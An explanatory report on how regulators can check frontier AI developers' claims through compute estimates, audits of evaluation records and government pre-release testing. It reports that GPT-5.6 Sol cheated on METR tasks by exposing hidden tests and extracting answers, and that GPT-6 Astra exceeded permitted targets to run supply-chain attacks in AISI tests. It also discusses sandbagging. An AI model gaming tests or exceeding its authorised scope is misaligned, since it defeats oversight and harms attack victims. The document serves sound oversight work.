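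One company's accounts can reveal how much computing power another company has. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. If each H100-equivalent costs $2 to $4 an hour, that would rent between 430,000 and 860,000 of them. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) used the business of the turbine supplier Solaris Energy to estimate how much power the site would have. But orders can arrive late, and a rental contract doesn't show whether the customer will train a new model or serve an old one.

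### Job advertisements, anonymous models and leaks

Evidence about the models themselves is scarcer and easier for a developer to manipulate. If a company advertises for specialists in virology evaluations, it probably expects its models to need such evaluations. But it may be planning for a model that doesn't exist yet, and a company with something to hide can recruit privately.

Developers sometimes test unreleased models on public leaderboards under invented names. Visitors to the site LMArena see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In spring 2024, strong models with names such as "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and within weeks OpenAI confirmed that one of them was its new GPT-4o. The votes give outsiders direct evidence of a model's quality, but only of how much people like its answers. The developer also chooses which version to enter. In April 2025, an experimental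 version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top of LMArena, but the version Meta released ranked far lower.

A company's published research shows which methods its staff were working on when they wrote it. But developers have good commercial reasons to leave out their best results, and a method may already be old when the paper appears. If a company publishes no papers on a subject, it could have stopped working on it, or the work could have become too valuable to publish.

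Press leaks can be much more specific. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discussed its computing infrastructure and Huawei's chips. The newsletter compared his statements with technical papers, supply-chain data and other reporting. Leaks should be checked against other sources in this way, because the leaker chose what to reveal and the speaker may have exaggerated even in private. Hardware claims are the easiest to check, while outsiders usually have nothing to compare with a leaked remark about an unreleased model's capabilities.

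### How accurate the estimates have been

Outside estimates can rarely be compared with later disclosures, and the cases below all concern hardware or its cost. Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity of two sites and found its estimates almost exact. At other sites, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips. Its analysts had adjusted the model using those same reference data, so these results probably overstate its accuracy at new sites.

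Timing has caused larger errors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its analysts had estimated that about 600 MW was operating at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by 1 April 2026. On 22 April, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only 200 MW was operating, or about 300 MW with cooling and other overheads. The 600 MW seems to have included overheads too, which would make the estimate twice the real figure. The analysts moved the date for 600 MW to late May. In the same month, an industry expert told them they had counted the wrong buildings at Meta's Prometheus site, and they reduced their estimate of its planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

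In one public dispute, an outside estimate was more accurate than the owner's claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI replied that the site had only 350 MW of cooling and would reach 1 GW in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a repost from Tom's Hardware. Drawing partly on the later SpaceX filing, Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power in January at 239 MW, about a quarter of what Musk claimed. The site passed 1 GW including cooling by mid-June, so Epoch AI's forecast was roughly right if it also counted cooling.

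Cost estimates may be less reliable. Epoch AI assumes that land, buildings and utility works cost $12 million per megawatt of IT power. A draft of the SpaceX filing gave $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, according to Morningstar. If both figures cover the same items, Epoch AI's assumption is more than four times too high for this site. SpaceX deleted its figure before publishing the filing, so that figure also needs some caution.

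The companies in these cases mostly had no reason to hide the sites. Nobody has tested the method against a developer trying to deceive satellite analysts, and its errors would presumably be larger in that case.

### From hardware to hidden capability

Analysts usually estimate how good an unreleased model is by starting with the developer's best public model and asking how much the developer could have improved on it since. The answer depends on the delay between the end of training and release. If a developer normally waits six months, it should have a model about six months ahead of its public one.

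One way to measure that lead is in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. For better methods, an analyst could use the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s range of 2 to 6 times a year. If training runs grow as fast as the largest sites, the hidden model's advantage is:

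effective compute advantage = 2^(d/7) × g^(d/12)

Here d is the delay in months and g is the yearly gain from better methods. With a delay of two months and a gain of 2, the hidden model has about 1.4 times the effective compute of the public one. With a delay of six months and a gain of 6, it has about 4.4 times as much.

Those delays are plausible, but there is little evidence for them because developers rarely say when training ended. The six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a few months both leave out models that developers never release. If a company releases five models after three months each and never releases a sixth, the average delay for its released models is three months, and an analyst who relies on that average will probably underestimate what the company has.

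Estimating abilities from effective compute is even harder, and many analysts skip it and extend a trend in test scores instead. If the best public score on a test has been rising by one point a month, they add two to six points for the hidden model. This works while progress is steady. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that its progress became much faster in 2026, and an analyst who extended the earlier trend would have underestimated its internal model when the estimate mattered most.

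Once a model is on sale, outsiders can partly check their earlier estimates of the developer's capabilities by testing the model and looking for evidence of when the developer first had it. Anthropic's account of its staff's use of Mythos, for example, shows that some version existed well before the public could try one. But the released version may be better than the one staff first had, because developers keep improving a model until launch. The developer may also have had a stronger model at the time that it never released. METR's staff have examined some unreleased models and can check an estimate directly, but most outsiders have to wait for a release, which may never happen.

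### Choosing whom to inspect

Public estimates are precise enough to rank companies and sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates, with ranges, of the compute five leading developers use, including what they rent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A regulator with authority over both sites but only one team of inspectors could easily decide to send it to Colossus 2.

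A regulator can also compare a list of sites from satellite images with the inventory of clusters a developer declares. Analysts sometimes find sites they weren't looking for, as Epoch AI's did when they searched for part of Meta's Prometheus and discovered new Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same business park. But an image rarely shows who is using a building. For example, Epoch AI marks Meta's use of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, as speculative. If Meta's inventory omitted that site, the regulator should ask Meta about it, but the omission wouldn't prove the inventory incomplete until someone confirmed that Meta was the tenant.

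Images of a data centre can't show which model ran there or what that model can do. Even a perfect estimate of Colossus 2's capacity wouldn't show whether its chips were used over the summer to train a new model, were used to serve customers or sat idle. Epoch AI says data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

### Hidden and divided sites

A developer that wanted to hide a large training run could use a site smaller than those Epoch AI tracks, which generally include only sites that will reach about 100 MW. At 40% utilisation, fewer than 10,000 of the chips used in Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days, using about 21 MW. That run would still cross the American threshold. The power needed for a run of this size will fall as chips become more efficient.

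Large sites can be hard to measure as well. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside, and substations in China are often inside buildings. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30% to 78%. A site's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

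Distributed training makes even good estimates of individual sites less useful. If a developer can divide one run among several data centres, as Google already does, its largest site no longer limits the size of its largest run. Adding up all its sites gives a safe upper limit, but usually far too high a one, because most of those chips will be used for other work.

### Relying on a few analysts

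Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Epoch AI and from SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells its fuller data to businesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* found that the two groups disagreed about Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI expected to be the first to reach 1 GW and SemiAnalysis ranked fourth.

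When outside analysts agree, a regulator should check whether they worked independently. For example, Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis as its source for one of Microsoft's sites. Epoch AI also bases its estimates of which chips xAI owns on its analysis of xAI's data centres, so its analysts have to avoid using those estimates to work out what is in the same data centres.

A regulator could begin at little cost, because Epoch AI's data and the Sentinel-2 images are free. Sharper images, drone flights and trained analysts cost more, but the work requires no access to the company and puts none of its secrets at risk. The regulator could keep a small team to re-estimate a few sites from the original images each year. If the team's results differed from Epoch AI's, the regulator could ask the site's owner for the number of chips.

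## Auditing the developer's own evaluation records

A regulator can use the test results that the developer's staff have kept to learn things about a model that satellite images can't show. With these records, the regulator can check many capability claims without running the model, though the records won't show how the model would do on a test that nobody ran.

### What a complete record contains

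Most tests of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) report only whether the agent passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that shortcuts and flaws in a test can make these scores too high or too low, and that a score can hide dangerous things the agent did along the way. The paper recommends that testers keep and study logs of each agent's inputs, execution and outputs.

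For each attempt at a task, an inspector needs:

- a fingerprint of the weights file, which identifies the checkpoint
- the exact wording of the task and of any standing instructions
- the version of the harness, with its tools, time limits and reasoning settings
- the full transcript, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and errors
- the score, with the grading code or the human grader's notes
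- the date, the person who started the test and the machines it ran on

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, reports a leak that nobody could have spotted from the scores. One agent in the official code for a test called TAU-bench came with worked examples, and some of these were real questions from the test. The researchers discovered the leak only after they had finished testing the agent, when they used software to analyse the logs. It looks like an honest mistake.

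### The audit in order

The inspector first asks for a list of every checkpoint the developer saved during the period and every test it ran on them, including abandoned tests. Tests use chips, so the inspector can compare this list with the job logs from the compute reconciliation. If the developer normally tests a checkpoint every week and three weeks are missing, the inspector should ask why.

Next, the developer deposits a cryptographic commitment to each record, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone edits the file. It must do this before it learns which records the inspector will choose.

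The inspector then regrades a random sample of answers. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 750 of 1,000 questions when it passed only 700. One in 15 of the reported passes is false, so an inspector who regrades 44 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. A developer that wants its model to look weak would instead record passes as failures. If the model passed 300 questions and the developer reported 200, regrading 23 of the 800 reported failures would give about the same chance of finding a false one. The inspector should therefore decide whether false passes or false failures are more likely before choosing which to sample.

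The inspector regrades the raw output of each sampled attempt with a separate copy of the grading code. The inspector also recalculates the overall score and checks which tasks it includes. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI compared its new model's score on all 122 tasks of a test with a score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model had worked on them. The exclusion is reasonable, but Fable's score on the full test could have been higher or lower.

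Finally, the inspector looks for tests that the developer ran and didn't report. Suppose a model's true score on a 200-question test is 70%. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, chance alone will raise the published score to about 75% on average. Publishing only the worst would lower it to about 65%. Regrading the published run wouldn't reveal the selection, because every transcript in it is genuine. The other nine runs might still appear in job logs, invoices from testing companies, early drafts of the report or staff messages about the results.

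### One set of transcripts, three results

Even with complete records, an inspector can get very different results depending on the scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

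METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
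|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting an attempt as a failure when the model cheats is reasonable because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model may still be able to do it, so this rule could wrongly support a developer's claim that a capability falls below a threshold. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either success or failure, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

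METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so testers may cause some of the cheating they observe.

A developer could report 11 hours to a regulator and 270 to investors without altering any transcripts. An inspector with the transcripts can calculate all three figures, and should ask for the scoring rule that the developer wrote down before the test. Such disputes may become more common. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

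### One model, two harnesses

The harness made a similar difference to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories. They mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

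OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. On that comparison Astra's score was almost 13 times as high, but with both models in the Standard harness it was about eight times as high.

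OpenAI had a good reason to prefer its own settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published about a month before Astra's release, describes how the company's researchers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, which had puzzled them. They found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, as OpenAI does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

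ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels because the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. But a regulator checking whether a model could cross a danger threshold should ask for results from the developer's best harness, even if it is private. A developer that reported only the Standard result would give an accurate number but greatly understate what its staff could do with the model.

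### The released model was different

An older case shows what can go wrong when outsiders test a different version of a model from the one the developer tested. In December 2024 OpenAI said its new o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems made by Epoch AI. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that the released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April.

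The released o3's lower score had several innocent explanations. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the December result came from settings that let the model use a lot of computing power for each answer. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize had tested the earlier version and confirmed that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and using less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. Epoch AI added that the two tests might have used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290.

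Epoch AI's result therefore didn't disprove the December claim, though anyone who had expected to buy a model that scored 25% had reason to feel misled. To check the claim, an inspector would have needed the December checkpoint's answers, its settings and the list of problems.

Those records might still not have settled whether the score was a fair measure of ability. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and had the solutions to all but 50. Having the solutions isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but an inspector would want to compare the model's score on the 50 held-out questions with its score on the rest. Only a large difference would mean much, because chance typically moves a score of 25% on 50 questions by about six points.

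### METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey

When a model passes most of the available tests, a developer may have to rely on its staff's judgement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

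METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined that argument. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version of that report.

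The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But five had at first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

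Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that it had counted one of the five as a no, even though that person had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people thought the model probably couldn't replace a researcher, and one hadn't said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it also produced an updated review without the criticism. One answer doesn't change the result much, but METR learned of the error only because Anthropic told it.

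METR had more serious objections to the survey's design. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, their answers would have looked the same as if they had all thought it impossible. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to help rule in or out ASL-4, a stricter level of its safety rules. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR treated these as minor problems and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although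 it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, because its own experiments had found that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them. Later in the year, it called informal staff polls at Anthropic very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would have missed part of the danger, because progress could accelerate enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

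METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, during months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. A regulator reviewing an unreleased model would have no public use to consider. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

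### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | Access and effort | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous capability in this system | Undisclosed models, capabilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment |
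| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | The developer ran the sampled tests as it described and didn't select only the favourable results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, staff and decisions, and continuous monitoring | The developer has no undisclosed major training run, provided the compute accounts are good enough | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between organisations |
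| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | The developer is complying even if it has tried hard to deceive the auditors | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

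The record audit described above is roughly an AAL-2 audit, so a regulator checking a completeness claim would still need a compute reconciliation. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company's best-known model is safe but overlook a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to AAL-1. METR could query the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

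The levels are a useful vocabulary, but Brundage and colleagues give no measured error rates for them, so a regulator shouldn't convert a level into a probability.

### Internal audit

A developer's own auditors can watch its records all year, while inspectors visit only occasionally. An internal audit department checks how a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors at an AI developer could examine the tests of a model, the systems that monitor and protect it, and how managers decide whether to release it.

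Internal auditors would be most useful to a regulator if they kept the register of checkpoints and tests. They could make sure that staff record every test when they run it. They could also compare the scores in each published report with the original scores. Because they work inside the company's security systems, they can read sensitive transcripts without sending them outside the company.

Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, which would be too slow for AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, and they suggest adding unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks. They also favour an audit department with its own head that brings in outside specialists for particular audits, which would make the necessary expertise easier to find and the results more credible.

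Outsiders may still see internal audit as a company checking its own work. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models, so a developer may recruit auditors from its technical teams and have them check controls they recently helped design. Good documentation can also hide poor practice. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to fix known vulnerabilities that attackers then exploited.

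According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

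Internal auditors can help an honest company find its mistakes, but they offer much less protection if the board wants to mislead the regulator. An inspector should read the auditors' working papers and ask them privately which records they requested but didn't receive.

### Fabricated and missing records

A cryptographic commitment shows that a file has not changed since the developer deposited its fingerprint, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. It is therefore safer if the testing software deposits the fingerprint automatically as each test finishes, before anyone has time to consider how the result will look.

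To find fabricated transcripts, an inspector can compare their dates and lengths with the job logs, since a long transcript takes a predictable amount of computing to produce. The inspector can also rerun a few tasks on the same checkpoint, though the new answers won't match the old ones word for word, because models choose their words partly at random. With access to the weights, the inspector can calculate how likely the model was to produce each word of the recorded answer. If a person or a much weaker model wrote the transcript, it will probably contain many words that the declared model would rarely choose. These checks can't detect sandbagging, because the transcripts will be genuine even though the test was misleading.

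Missing records are harder to interpret because researchers run informal tests and delete large files to save space, especially early in a project. The inspector can start by calculating how much the missing records could change the result. Suppose a developer claims that its model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 10% of the time. The developer ran 500 attempts but can produce only 460 transcripts, and 25 of those (about 5%) show successes. If all 40 missing attempts were successes, the true rate would be 65 out of 500, or 13%. The surviving records therefore don't establish the claim, though the developer may well be right.

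If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. They also recommend giving the company a fair way to dispute the decision. If records have been lost, a regulator could start with the milder step of having the developer repeat the test under observation.

Much of the work is reading transcripts. If each of the 44 transcripts in the earlier example took half an hour, regrading them would take 22 hours, but a transcript of an agent that worked for days could take far longer. Software can search thousands of logs for signs of cheating or leaked answers, but people still have to check the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a manual check of a sample of the logs its software had flagged. The inspector should also read a few logs that the software passed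 as clean, to look for problems it missed.

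## Government testing of models before release

If a developer never ran a test on its model, someone outside the company has to run it to find out how the model would do. The European Commission can compel such testing, at least for models on the EU market, but government testers in the United States and Britain need the developer's consent.

### What the agreements cover

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to AISI's blog. In April it agreed to run joint tests with a new American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American institute signed its first agreements with developers that August. OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements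 Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements aren't legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the easiest cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. It did worse than human experts on biology questions, but sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software. The testers also ran three other models for comparison. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

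In 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept working with both companies. AISI also worked more closely with OpenAI that year. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in return, and concluded that ongoing work like this yields more than a single test before each release.

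CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing models' hacking abilities. Government agencies would use a classified benchmark to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. A draft had proposed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government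 access to frontier models*. The administration finalised the details in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later, the administration still hadn't published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The table compares the publicly announced terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Time allowed | Who may publish results | Models not meant for release |
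|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| AISI with OpenAI on biological safeguards, 2025 | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, monitors' reasoning | Continuing from May 2025 | Not stated, though OpenAI published an account | Not mentioned |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
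| US voluntary framework, June to August 2026 | Covered frontier models | Up to 30 days | Not public | Access precedes a planned release |

Testers sometimes see models that the public can't use. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models "that remain unreleased", which it did not name. But a developer could keep every published promise without submitting a model it built only for its own researchers. A regulator negotiating the next agreement should make a model's first substantial internal use the trigger for testing, whether or not the company plans to release it.

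### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

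The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a considerable advance. Whether releasing the model would have been dangerous also depends on safeguards and on how well potential victims defend themselves.

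Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. AISI's figures don't show a clear difference between the two models. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts and averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. In April, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, presumably with somewhat different tasks or settings. That is 4.4 points above the 68.6% figure, a larger difference than the 2.8 points between the two models.

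### GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs of a simulated security test, the model went outside the permitted targets and completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

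By contrast, OpenAI had described Astra in its safety overview as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both results may be accurate, because OpenAI mostly simulated ordinary programming, while AISI gave Astra a hacking job without its usual safeguards. In Astra's favour, AISI found that it often asked permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. OpenAI's statement that Astra stays within scope is still too broad. An inspector should ask the company to restate it with the type of task, the safeguards in place and the rate of violations.

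On 1 December 2026, AISI published a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

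Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. This result is much firmer than the one for Mythos Preview, but it applies only to the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that there was no security team and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. OpenAI adds that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the results were published, so testing a model before release doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results by then.

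### Re-testing a claimed score

Some claims are simple enough for a tester to check by repeating the developer's measurement. Suppose a developer claims that its model scores 70% on a test, and a government tester gets 60% on 100 fresh questions of equal difficulty. If the true score is 70%, the standard error (the typical size of the variation due to chance) is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

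The 10-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, so the tester has good reason to ask for an explanation. With only 43 questions, the standard error is 7 points and the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

The developer's own score may also come from a small test. If that test had 200 questions, both scores vary by chance, and the gap between the developer's score and the score on 100 fresh questions falls to about 1.7 standard errors.

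It is better to decide on the number of questions in advance. If the model's true score is 60%, a tester who uses 100 questions and treats a gap of two standard errors as suspicious will miss the false claim about four times in ten. To catch it 80% of the time, the tester needs about 170 questions. Asking the same 43 questions ten times each averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't replace asking more questions, because those 43 may still happen to suit the model badly.

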